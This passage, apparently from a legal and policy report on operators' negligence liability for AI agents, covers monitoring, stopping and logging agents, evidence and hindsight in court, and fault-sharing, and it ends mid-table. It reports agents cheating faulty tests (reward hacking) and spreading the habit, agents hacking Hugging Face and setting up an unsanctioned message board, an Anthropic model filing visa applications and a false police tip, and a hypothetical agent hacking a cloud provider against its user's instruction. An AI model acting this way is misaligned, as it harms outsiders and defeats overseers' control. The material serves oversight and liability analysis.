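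A company can test whether its reviewers catch harmful requests by planting some, as Anthropic did with its testers, and making sure that approving one has no effect. If reviewers catch 18 out of 20, the company has good evidence that the checkpoint works. If they catch only three, it should give them fewer requests or better information. If it changed nothing after that result, it would find it very hard to convince a court that it had taken reasonable care.

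## Monitoring agents, stopping them and keeping logs

Even with good checkpoints, most of an agent's actions happen without anyone's approval. The operator therefore needs a way to notice when those actions start going wrong, and someone who can stop the agent before the harm grows. The operator also needs logs, because without them staff cannot reconstruct what an agent did overnight.

### What to watch

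An operator should watch what its agent does, how much it spends, which systems and data it opens, and whether it is still doing the task it was given. The company that manages 900 flats can do some of this by counting. If its repairs agent normally closes two reports a night as duplicates, 30 in one night should trigger an alert, and so should a contractor whose invoices suddenly triple.

Unusual access can be a warning before harm occurs. At PocketOS, the agent's use of a token from an unrelated file was such a warning. But the deletion happened so quickly that an alert would have helped only if it had automatically paused the agent.

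Departures from the task are harder to detect, because each step may look normal. In Yao's Davos example, the trouble began when the agent moved from asking for meetings to agreeing to pay for a sponsorship. A monitor can detect that only if it can compare the agent's actions with the original request.

The company should also check what happens after the agent closes a report, because one wrongly closed heating report barely changes the night's totals. A second message from the tenant within a day is an easy sign to track and a fairly reliable one that something went wrong.

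### People, fixed rules and AI monitors

A person, a set of fixed rules or another AI model can monitor an agent. The figures in the table are based on the assumptions that the agent takes 10,000 actions a day, a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, and an AI check costs one cent.

| Monitor | Daily cost | Speed | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person who reads everything | 83 hours of work | Minutes to days | Misses more as attention fades |
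| Fixed rules, such as an alert on any payment over $500 | Almost nothing | Milliseconds | Miss anything nobody wrote a rule for |
| Another AI model | $100 | Seconds | Misjudges context, in ways that are hard to predict |

Fixed rules suit anything the operator can define exactly, such as a spending total. An AI model can read a tenant's message and judge whether "no hot water again" is a duplicate. People can look into the few difficult cases, for example by phoning the tenant.

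OpenAI combines monitoring, stopping and logging in its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox and needed no review. A second AI agent reviewed the other 720, approving 713 and refusing seven. After the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

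Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times, and the AI reviewer cut that to three. The snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes, and that number matters most to anyone the agent might harm.

OpenAI also monitors the agents its own staff use. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that in March the company's monitor read sessions after they had ended and sent suspicious ones to people. Checking sessions afterwards can reveal a pattern of bad behaviour, but it is too late to prevent a sudden deletion.

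By October OpenAI was describing a layered system meant to let people intervene before an incident escalates. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes that read the model's internal activity, a model that reviews the agent's behaviour, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. Few operators could copy the probes, because they usually can't access the model's internal activity. But any operator can run a simple check on everything and a more thorough one on whatever the first check flags.

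### How a 1% error rate produces 100 alerts a day

A monitor that wrongly flags only 1% of harmless actions can still produce mostly false alerts, because almost all actions are harmless. Suppose it checks 10,000 actions a day, five of which are harmful, and catches four of those five. It also raises about 100 false alerts, so a reviewer gets about 104 alerts, of which only four are real. Reviewing them all would take nearly nine hours at five minutes each.

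OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports a similar problem in a study of AI models that audit agents' logs. The models caught about 98% of reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check, but raised three false alarms for every two real catches. False alarms would make up an even larger share of the alerts for an agent that rarely misbehaves.

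A second check can shorten the list. If it dismissed 90% of the false alerts and kept 90% of the real ones, the reviewer would get about 14 alerts a day, three or four of them real. It would also dismiss a real alert about every two and a half days. That may be acceptable for routine bookings, but the company should probably send every alert about heating or gas straight to a person.

### Getting an alert to someone who can stop the agent

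On the morning of Knight Capital's trading losses, its systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened. According to the SEC's order, Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Knight had the information in time to prevent the loss but had not made anyone responsible for acting on it.

An alert should go to a named person who is on duty, understands what the agent does and can stop it without asking a manager. If that person doesn't respond within a set time, the alert should go to someone else. The repairs agent works at three in the morning, so an alert that sits unread in an office inbox until nine is nearly useless.

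The required response time depends on how much harm the agent can do each minute, as in the exposure formula. When even a minute is too long, the monitor should pause the agent first and then call a person. Pausing the agent for all 100 false alerts would make it useless, so the operator should reserve automatic pauses for the most dangerous actions.

### Stopping an agent safely

Typing "stop" into the agent's chat window only gives it an instruction, which it may not follow. It is more dependable to revoke the agent's credentials, block its tools and cancel any jobs it has scheduled or passed to other agents. The agent should not have permission to change these controls.

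Stopping an agent halfway through a job can also cause harm. Suppose the repairs agent is moving 900 tenants' records to a new system and someone stops it after 400. Staff now have two incomplete lists and may not know which to trust. The company could let the agent finish the batch, reverse the changes, or freeze both lists until someone compares them. It should choose before the job starts, since staff will have little time to decide during an emergency.

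Payments are harder to handle because the company may not be able to reverse them. If the agent stops after sending a payment but before recording it, an employee may pay the same invoice again. Recording each payment as "pending" before sending it would at least let staff see which ones to check.

When an agent is stopped, someone also has to take over its work. If the repairs agent goes offline on a January night, a report of a dead boiler could sit unread until morning, which is the harm the company wanted to avoid. Stopping the agent should therefore automatically send tenants' messages to an on-call employee. A partial stop is often better. For example, the company could remove the agent's power to close reports but let it keep booking contractors.

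Operators should practise all this in a test system. Knight increased its losses during the emergency by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly.

### Watching many agents as a group

Some operators run hundreds of agents that read one another's work, and a bad habit can spread among them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. An agent could report the fault, submit honest code anyway, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code just to pass the test.

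When working alone, 7% of agents running one OpenAI model cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

Rejecting cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents (34%) still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission, and that any visible cheat shows other agents a method that works. The second effect would explain why rejected cheats also spread.

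In another experiment, each agent in a network of 256 could see the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent always cheated. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was only 12% after three rounds.

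The results depended heavily on the model and the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. None of the 3,055 agents on the second network problem cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems, so it is unclear how often cheating would spread in an ordinary business.

Still, the study is a good reason to monitor agents as a group. If an alert goes off only when one agent skips a check three times in a day, 100 agents could each skip it once without triggering the alert. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the agents that hacked Hugging Face in July left behind an unsanctioned message board. An investigator who read only one agent's transcript would have missed most of what the group did.

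The study also suggests that once a monitor finds a bad piece of work, deleting it from shared files should be safer than marking it as rejected. The operator can warn the other agents, and restarting them may help. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figure was 39%.

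### What a useful log contains

A log should let someone who was not there work out what the agent did, what it could have done and who knew about it. For most agents it should contain:

- the instructions, from both the operator and the user
- the model's version and settings
- the agent's permissions at the time
- every tool call, with its time and result
- every approval, including who gave it and what they could see
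- every alert, and who received it
- every intervention, including who stopped or restarted the agent

Companies may forget to log the model version and the agent's permissions, because neither appears in a conversation with the agent. Investigators need the version to rerun the task on the same model, and the permissions to tell whether the agent got around a limit or never had one.

Yao would use the log to find where an agent's work departed from what the user had authorised. The log would need to include the agent's intermediate steps, because a record of only the request for a speaking slot and the final bill would not show when the agent started discussing sponsorship.

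It is less clear how much weight to give the agent's reasoning. At a Senate hearing in September, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, recommended preserving agents' "chain of thought", the text a model produces as it works through a problem. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) covers the hearing. The chain of thought is worth keeping because it can help investigators decide where to look, but it may leave out what caused the agent's behaviour. Records of tool calls are better evidence of what happened.

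Keeping everything also makes a log expensive to read. Hall and Thompson describe METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, which involved about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million fragments of files from the message board. METR used AI to read them and spent roughly $400,000 on it. A small company could not afford that, so it should at least label each log entry with the job, customer and type of action.

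### Keeping logs long enough and protecting them

Storage is rarely the main cost of keeping logs. Logging 10,000 actions a day at five kilobytes each produces about 18 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick. In many US states an injured person has two or three years to sue, so a company that deletes its logs after a few months may have no evidence left to defend itself. A sensible compromise is to keep full logs for some months, and to keep records of payments, approvals, alerts and serious incidents until the deadline for suing has passed.

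Privacy is a better reason to delete logs. The repairs agent's log would contain tenants' addresses, health problems and the dates they are away, which could help a burglar. EU data protection law generally forbids companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. An operator can reduce the risk by masking names, leaving out passwords and bank details, and limiting who can read the log.

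A lawsuit can force a company to keep records it planned to delete. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted. Newspapers were suing the company for copyright infringement, and the conversations might have been evidence. For months, OpenAI kept chats from millions of people who had no connection to the case.

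The operator also has to protect logs from alteration. It should store them where neither the agent nor the staff who run it can edit them. It can also add a hash to each entry, which is a short code calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If anyone later changes an entry, its hash no longer matches, and neither do those that follow. Someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate all the hashes, so the operator should regularly send the latest one to an outsider. These measures don't prove that the entries were complete or accurate when they were made.

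### Penalties for destroying evidence

In the US, a company must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, which may be long before anyone sues. The management company would probably reach that point when it learned that a tenant was in hospital after its agent had closed her report. It would then have to switch off any automatic deletion of the relevant logs.

Federal courts handle lost electronic evidence under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The rule applies if a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the evidence and nobody can replace it. If the loss hurts the other side's case, the judge can order measures to make up for it. The harshest penalties require proof that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. With that proof, the judge may tell the jury to presume the evidence was unfavourable, or decide the whole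 case against that party. State courts have their own rules, and some are stricter about careless losses.

Automatic deletion does not excuse a company from its duty to preserve evidence. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued Google over its app store. Google had left employees to decide which chats to save, even after its duty to preserve evidence began, and many chats were automatically deleted after 24 hours. In 2023 the judge told the jury that it could infer that the missing messages would have hurt Google's case. A company that overwrites its agents' logs every week could face the same instruction.

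Knowingly destroying or falsifying records to obstruct a federal investigation is also a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

### What the EU AI Act requires of operators

The EU's AI Act turns several of these precautions into legal duties, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act with this year's amendments. Under Article 26, an operator of a high-risk system must:

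- use it according to the provider's instructions
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor it, and suspend its use if it may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights
- keep the logs it generates automatically, as far as the operator controls them, for at least six months
- immediately tell the provider, and then the authorities, about any serious incident

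Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can stop it in a safe state. An operator that breaches Article 26 faces a fine of up to €15 million or, for larger companies, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is more.

Whether these duties apply to an agent depends on its purpose, regardless of how autonomous it is. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. An agent that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk, but a coding agent usually is not, even if it deletes a company's database. The repairs agent probably isn't high-risk either, although an agent that checked prospective tenants' creditworthiness probably would be.

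None of the operator duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amending regulation (Council of the European Union, 2026) moves the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It did not change the content of Article 26, so operators know what they will have to do.

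Operators of any AI system have a lighter duty to take measures to support "AI literacy" among the staff who use it. The amended text does not require them to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. The management company would have this duty if it operated in the EU, even though its repairs agent is not high-risk.

### What to do after an incident

US courts generally expect someone who has injured another person, or created a continuing danger, to take reasonable care to prevent further harm. This can apply even if the original conduct was not careless. An operator that supervised its agent very well could therefore still be negligent in how it responds to an accident.

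The immediate priorities are to stop the agent, or at least remove the permission involved, and to help anyone in danger. If the management company learns that its agent has closed a report of a broken boiler, it should send someone to the flat before investigating why. It should then check for other reports the agent closed in the same way.

Staff should also copy the logs, the agent's instructions and its settings before changing anything, because a restart or an update can erase them. Other companies may hold part of the evidence. For example, a hosting firm's records might show which command deleted a database. The firm may soon delete those records under its own rules, so the operator should quickly ask it to keep them.

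People who might suffer harm need to know early enough to protect themselves, for example by cancelling a card or arranging other heating. The operator should also tell the developer, because other customers may be running the same model, and its own insurer, because many policies require prompt notice. If personal data has leaked, EU law usually gives the operator 72 hours to notify the regulator, and US states have their own deadlines. An operator that worries a warning will sound like a confession can describe the danger without discussing whose fault it was.

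The US government has also begun to demand notice of incidents, at least from AI companies. On 9 October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, told them to disclose incidents involving their models immediately, repair any harm and prevent similar incidents. The task force said the process "is not optional" in its statement, which Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*.

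Anthropic had just reported that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form, one in May and 19 in August. The department had not processed any of them. Police in Philadelphia also said they had received a false tip about a homicide from an Anthropic model. Anthropic told the task force that it discovered the incidents in late September. If those incidents include the visa applications, Anthropic took about four months to notice the one from May.

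The warning's legal force is doubtful. The statement specified no penalties, and the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. One of its leaders, Emil Michael, is to build a system for AI labs to report incidents. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls the directive a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI firms. Since the directive concerns companies and "their models", it probably does not cover a property manager using someone else's model. But a developer that kept an incident quiet could no longer claim it did not know what the government expected.

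Finally, the operator has to correct both the harm and its cause. Restoring a deleted file or reversing a payment deals with the harm, but the same agent with the same permissions could repeat the mistake. Before restarting the agent, the operator should recreate the failure in a test system and confirm that the fix prevents it. After the restart, the operator should go back to approving the actions involved until the agent has built up a new track record.

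## Judging after an accident whether supervision fell short

An operator chooses an agent's limits, checkpoints and monitoring before anything has gone wrong, whereas a court works back from an injury to what the operator left out. To prove breach and causation, the claimant has to name a missing precaution and show that it was reasonable given what the operator knew or should have known at the time, and that it would have prevented the harm.

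### Naming the missing precaution

A demanding precaution would almost certainly have prevented the accident, but a jury may find it unreasonable. A cheap one is easier to call reasonable, but it may not have helped. The tenant whose report of a dead boiler was closed by the repairs agent could choose among these:

| Missing precaution | Was it reasonable? | Would it have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|
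| An employee reads every message, day and night | Probably not, for a company with 900 flats | Almost certainly |
| A person on call approves the closing of any heating report | Probably, because there would be few | Probably, if that person read the report properly |
| An alert if the tenant writes again within a day | Yes, because it costs almost nothing | Only if she wrote again |
| A monthly sample of closed reports | Yes | No |

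Her best choice is probably to argue that the company should have required approval of heating reports. She would still have to show that approval would more likely than not have prevented her injury, which is hard when a precaution works less than half the time. Suppose reviewers would catch 40% of wrongly closed heating reports. The Hand formula could easily require the review, since preventing 40% of such injuries is worth a few minutes of staff time a day. But each injured tenant could show only a 40% chance that the review would have helped her. If courts applied the rule strictly, every claim would fail, and the company could skip the review without owing damages.

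An operator who is sued could argue that a human checkpoint would have made no difference. There is some evidence for this, since the testers Anthropic hired refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

Courts have partly dealt with the problem of proving that carelessness caused a harm. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), doctors at a naval hospital prescribed a woman twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she died of a rare lung disease. A federal appeals court held that if carelessness makes a particular kind of harm more likely, and that harm then happens, a court may infer that the carelessness caused it. Some states also allow damages for a lost chance of survival, though mostly only in medical cases. If a patient lost a 40% chance of survival, the award would be 40% of the full damages.

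### How hindsight changes the judgment

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average, compared with 57% among those who had read that the British won.

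In 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how hindsight affects judgments of negligence. Some participants had to decide whether a city should pay for an operator to watch a drawbridge through the winter, in case debris built up and caused a flood. Only 24% thought it should. Others, acting as jurors, heard much the same evidence but were told that a flood had happened, and 57% of them found the city negligent for not having an operator. Warning jurors about hindsight made no significant difference.

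An effect of this size could easily change the result of a case about an agent. The hosting firm that used caps and human approval had a 0.2% chance per year of deleting a client's data. Round-the-clock monitoring would have cost $120,000 a year, which was worthwhile only if that chance was above 4%. After a deletion, a juror might well believe the chance had been 5%, and would then wrongly find the firm careless for not having the monitoring.

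Detailed logs can make hindsight bias worse. Once people know an accident followed, an entry showing that the agent opened an unfamiliar file looks like an obvious warning. But it might have been one of 10,000 actions that day, of which perhaps 50 others looked just as odd and caused no harm. The operator's lawyers should show the jury those as well. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat an AI's unexpected conduct as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards, and advises companies to document their risk controls. A dated assessment that includes the reasons for rejecting a precaution is probably the best protection, because it shows how the risk looked before the accident.

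Whether an accident was foreseeable also depends on when it happened. Lawyers quoted in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect that more frequent hacking by agents could make later breaches easier to call foreseeable. But a jury should not use an incident from July 2026 to judge what a company ought to have known in January of that year.

### When the operator holds the records

Hindsight helps claimants only if they reach trial. Before that, they need evidence, and most of it belongs to the operator and its suppliers. US claimants can demand documents through discovery, the pre-trial exchange of evidence, but someone has to pay to have them read and interpreted.

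Ramakrishnan thinks people injured by a model's egregious behaviour will usually find enough evidence of carelessness in the end, but the cost of finding it reduces what they can expect from a settlement and may stop them suing. He calls this the proof-of-breach problem. For example, a claim for $80,000 with a 70% chance of success is worth $56,000, but only $6,000 if the claimant has to pay an expert $50,000 to prove breach.

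Suitable experts may also be hard to find. Ramakrishnan points out that many independent specialists used to work for the leading AI companies, may still own shares in them, and depend on them for access to models.

An expert also can't count on making the agent repeat its mistake. If it wrongly closes a particular report once in 1,000 tries, an expert who reran the task 200 times would have only an 18% chance of seeing the error. The developer may also have withdrawn that version of the model by then. An expert can inspect ordinary code, at some expense, but some members of IMDA's group pointed out that nobody can say exactly how many examples a model needs to be properly trained.

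These difficulties are greater in a claim against the developer than in one against the company. In a claim against the company, the tenant does not need to know why the model confused two messages if she can show that it often does so and that nobody checked. She needs the company's settings, approvals and earlier complaints, which are ordinary business records.

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes using an agent's observable features as evidence about the people behind it. The agent's pursuit of goals would stand in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety architecture for the standard of care. A graph of who influenced what would then help a court divide the blame. The safety architecture seems the most useful of these features, because people chose it. An agent's apparent foresight is weaker evidence, since the agent may predict a harm that nobody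 at the company had considered.

The EU has used disclosure duties and presumptions to ease the burden of proof in claims over defective products, but a US negligence claimant has to rely mainly on older doctrines.

### Inferring carelessness from the accident

In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window in Liverpool and hit a man walking past. He could not say what anyone inside had done wrong. The court let his claim succeed anyway, because barrels do not usually fall out of warehouses unless somebody has been careless. Lawyers call this inference res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In most US states, a jury may, but need not, use it to find negligence without direct proof.

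US courts use two main tests. The older one requires the defendant to have had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. That works for a simple object such as a barrel, but an operator shares control of its agent with the developer, the system provider and the companies that supply the agent's tools.

A claimant could point to *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), in which a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. California's Supreme Court allowed an inference of negligence against all the doctors and nurses involved, partly to make them explain what had happened. But courts have rarely extended that decision beyond unconscious patients.

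The newer test, from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, is whether such an accident ordinarily happens because of negligence by people in the defendant's position. For agents, the answer can be uncertain, as the hosting example shows. Suppose a careful firm has a 0.2% yearly chance of a disastrous deletion and a firm that takes no precautions has a 2% chance. If half of all firms are careless, 91% of deletions happen at careless firms, and it is sound to infer negligence from a deletion. If only one firm in 20 is careless, the figure is 34%, and most of the firms that a jury blamed would have done nothing wrong.

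Nobody has good figures on how many operators are careless or how much their precautions reduce the risk, so a court should be reluctant to infer negligence from an agent's mistake alone. The inference is stronger when a basic precaution makes the accident almost impossible. An agent that makes 10,000 payments overnight is more like the barrel that fell from a warehouse window in Byrne v Boadle, because a working spending cap would have stopped it.

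Courts also limit the inference of negligence in ordinary accidents. Law360's *Fla. Panel Nixes Negligence Inference In Motorcycle Crash* reports that a Florida appeals court ordered a new trial for a motorcyclist whose bike tipped over and injured his passenger. The trial judge had wrongly told jurors that they could infer negligence unless the motorcyclist proved otherwise.

### Whether the malfunction doctrine should reach operators

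Ramakrishnan proposes a more specific rule for AI. If a model has clearly malfunctioned, the claimant could put the question of breach to a jury without expert testimony or any other evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the defendant would have to prove that it took reasonable care. The idea comes from product liability law, where many states accept an obvious malfunction as evidence of a defect.

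He suggests two definitions of malfunction, which courts could use separately or together. A model would malfunction if it did something that would be seriously unlawful and injurious if a person did it, such as an intentional tort or a crime. It would also malfunction if it violated a clear safety expectation held by its users or third parties. A chatbot that encouraged a user to commit suicide would meet both definitions.

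One objection is that claimants would stop looking for evidence of how AI companies manage risk, which can be useful to regulators and the public. Ramakrishnan replies that it is unfair to make an injured person bear extra costs for everyone else's benefit. Claimants would also still have a reason to look for this evidence, because punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant, depend on how badly the defendant behaved.

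Ramakrishnan wrote the malfunction rule for developers, and the reasoning fits them best. If a model commits fraud, its developer probably either missed a serious tendency that testing would have revealed or knew about it and released the model anyway. The fraud reveals much less about the operator, which did not train the model and may have supervised it well. Ramakrishnan allows in a footnote that others in the supply chain might owe similar but more limited duties. That remark concerns his separate proposal to widen the duty of care, so it gives little support for extending the malfunction rule.

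Extending the rule to every operator would therefore be a mistake, but there is a good case for a narrower version. It would let a jury infer carelessness if the agent did something that an ordinary limit or checkpoint should have stopped, or if the operator kept no usable record of what happened. The operator could answer by producing its settings and logs, which it can do far more easily than the claimant can reconstruct them. The narrower rule would also give operators a reason to keep logs.

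Even the original rule would not cover many of the mistakes agents make. An employee who wrongly closed a repair report would commit no crime or intentional tort, so the tenant would have to argue that people clearly expect a landlord's system not to discard reports of broken heating. That argument is plausible but less certain.

### The lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack

The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a much clearer case, because a person who did the same would probably have committed a crime. On 29 September 2026 a public interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI over the attack in California state court. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the central allegation, that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running out of control without proper safeguards and failed to rein them in. The nonprofit argued that "OpenAI is responsible for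 the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

The suit avoids some of the usual difficulties. OpenAI both built the agents and ran them, so it can't easily blame a separate developer or operator. California's AB 316 also stops it from arguing that the AI acted autonomously. If the nonprofit can prove that OpenAI knew about the agents beforehand, hindsight will matter much less, because jurors won't have to estimate how predictable the danger was.

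But the nonprofit is not the company the agents attacked, so it may first have to show that it has standing to sue. It filed the case only in late September, so a court has had little time to test the allegations. Eight weeks before the suit, Stan (2026) reported in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that the law had no clear answer.

### Singapore's hypothetical: an agent that hacks to book a class

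IMDA's group considered a similar attack in which almost everyone had behaved sensibly. Alice uses a personal assistant sold by Company Y, an agent that clicks and types on a computer as a person would. She stores her contact details, card details and a payment limit in a document with a cloud provider, Z. With each task, she tells the agent to ask her before it buys anything, opens sensitive data she has not authorised, or takes any other high-impact action.

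One night Alice asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. The agent can't open the document because Z's service is down for maintenance, so it hacks into Z's servers to get it. Z suffers more downtime and loses money. The hack also exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers become victims of identity theft.

The agent recognised in its written reasoning that this was a high-impact action that needed Alice's permission, but it went ahead because she was asleep and the class might fill up.

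The group considered what each party controlled and what it could reasonably have done.

| Party | Possible fault | What makes it hard to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Weak training in following instructions, weak guardrails against illegal acts, or no warning about either | It cannot foresee every use of its model |
| Tool provider | No block on harmful actions in the browser | The tool worked correctly |
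| Company Y | Too little testing, or poor features for human oversight | It had warned that the agent might act unexpectedly |
| Alice | Not watching the agent | Constant watching is a heavy burden for a non-technical user |
| Cloud provider Z | No defences aimed at agents | Its security met industry standards |

Duty of care was a difficulty as well as breach. Singapore law requires a sufficiently close relationship before one party owes another this duty, and Company Y had no such relationship with Z's other customers. A duty to them could become a duty to everyone. Some members replied that companies that sell software at scale already expect to fix its security flaws, but the group did not settle where such a duty should end.

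Causation was hard to establish because the agent had Alice's instruction and overrode it. If the agent's written reasoning reflects why it acted, which nobody can be sure of, a more careful instruction would probably have made no difference. The loss might also be too remote, because hacking a server is an extreme step for an assistant that books restaurants, though several incidents this year have made it easier to foresee.

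The group accepted that the hack could have happened even if every party had taken reasonable care. Under negligence law, Z and the victims of identity theft would then bear their own losses. The group did not decide whether that is right, but suggested considering how open each party had been about the risks, who profits from the agent, and whether it was reasonable to rely on it. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, also questions whether negligence is adequate when reasonable care cannot remove the risk to outsiders.

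However, Company Y may be more at fault than the hypothetical suggests. Alice relied only on an instruction, and the paper mentions no technical control that would have made the agent wait for her. Z or its customers could argue that Company Y should have had such a control. Company Y would reply that a simple filter can fail to distinguish hacking from ordinary browsing, and that restricting a general-purpose assistant to approved websites would ruin it. The argument against restricting websites would be harder to make for a business that uses an agent for one job, because it usually knows which systems the agent needs.

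### Dividing the loss between several parties

When several parties were careless, juries in most US states can assign each a percentage of the fault, a system called comparative fault. Claimants who were also careless usually receive less in damages, and in many states they receive nothing if they were mostly to blame.

Suppose the tenant's losses are $1 million, and a jury assigns 60% of the fault to the management company, 30% to the system provider that built the agent, and 10% to the model developer. Under several liability, each pays only its own share, so the company pays $600,000. Under joint and several liability, the tenant can collect the whole $1 million from the company, which then has to recover $400,000 from the others. If one of the others is bankrupt, the tenant bears that loss under several liability, but the company bears it under joint and several liability. States differ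 on which rule applies, and many mix the two.

The company's contract with the system provider may already cover this. If the provider agreed to an indemnity, a promise to cover the company's losses, for harm caused by defects in the agent, the company could recover some of what it paid. The tenant's rights would stay the same, since she never signed the contract.

An indemnity often covers less than it seems to. A supplier may limit its total liability to a year's fees, say $50,000. If joint and several liability applied and the limit covered this kind of claim, the company would recover $50,000 from the provider and $100,000 from the developer, and bear $850,000 itself. An indemnity can also require the operator to protect the supplier. US courts generally require clear wording before they make one party pay for another's negligence.

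IMDA's group worried that if every supplier disclaimed responsibility, the end user would bear the whole risk. Singapore and some other jurisdictions restrict unfair disclaimers. An operator that can't negotiate a better indemnity can still use the contract to plan its supervision. If the supplier accepts no responsibility for payment errors, for example, the operator has good reason to set its own cap on payments.

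### How a jury divided the blame in *Benavides v. Tesla*

The best-known recent case in which a jury divided fault between a supervising human and a developer arose from a car crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

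Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to him and 33% to Tesla. According to CBT News, Tesla owed compensatory damages of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. Those sums were Tesla's 33% share of about $129 million in total losses. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the claimants.

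The case also shows why records matter. Tesla told the claimants it did not have some of the crash data, but an expert they hired then recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had not hidden anything.

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber and other business groups filed a brief in July opposing any duty to adopt features that are not standard in the car industry. Their position resembles the argument from custom that failed in *The T.J. Hooper*. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment.

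An operator of AI agents resembles McGee in that it relies on someone else's system and has to supervise it. The verdict suggests that jurors may put most of the blame on whoever was supposed to be watching, even when they also think the product was badly designed. A jury could be less forgiving of a company, though, because a company has months to set limits and arrange for someone to be on duty, while McGee was one driver who looked away for a few seconds.

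The claims against Tesla were also for defective design and inadequate warnings, so the verdict does not set a standard of care for operators. Tesla had only a third of the fault, but it will owe nearly twice the entire compensatory loss if the punitive award survives the appeal.

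## When poor supervision is a crime

Most careless supervision of AI agents is not a crime, even when the civil damages would bankrupt the company, because prosecutors must prove every element of an offence beyond reasonable doubt. For most serious offences, one element is the defendant's state of mind. Criminal courts also don't divide guilt into percentages, as a civil jury did with fault when it assigned 67% to George McGee for his careless supervision in the Tesla crash in Key Largo.

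### How much fault a crime requires

Many US states grade fault using the levels in the Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962. The table applies these levels to one case, in which a manager at the company with 900 flats switches off human approval for closing heating reports, the repairs agent wrongly closes one, and a tenant dies of cold.

| Level of fault | What prosecutors must prove | When it would apply to the manager |
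|---|---|---|
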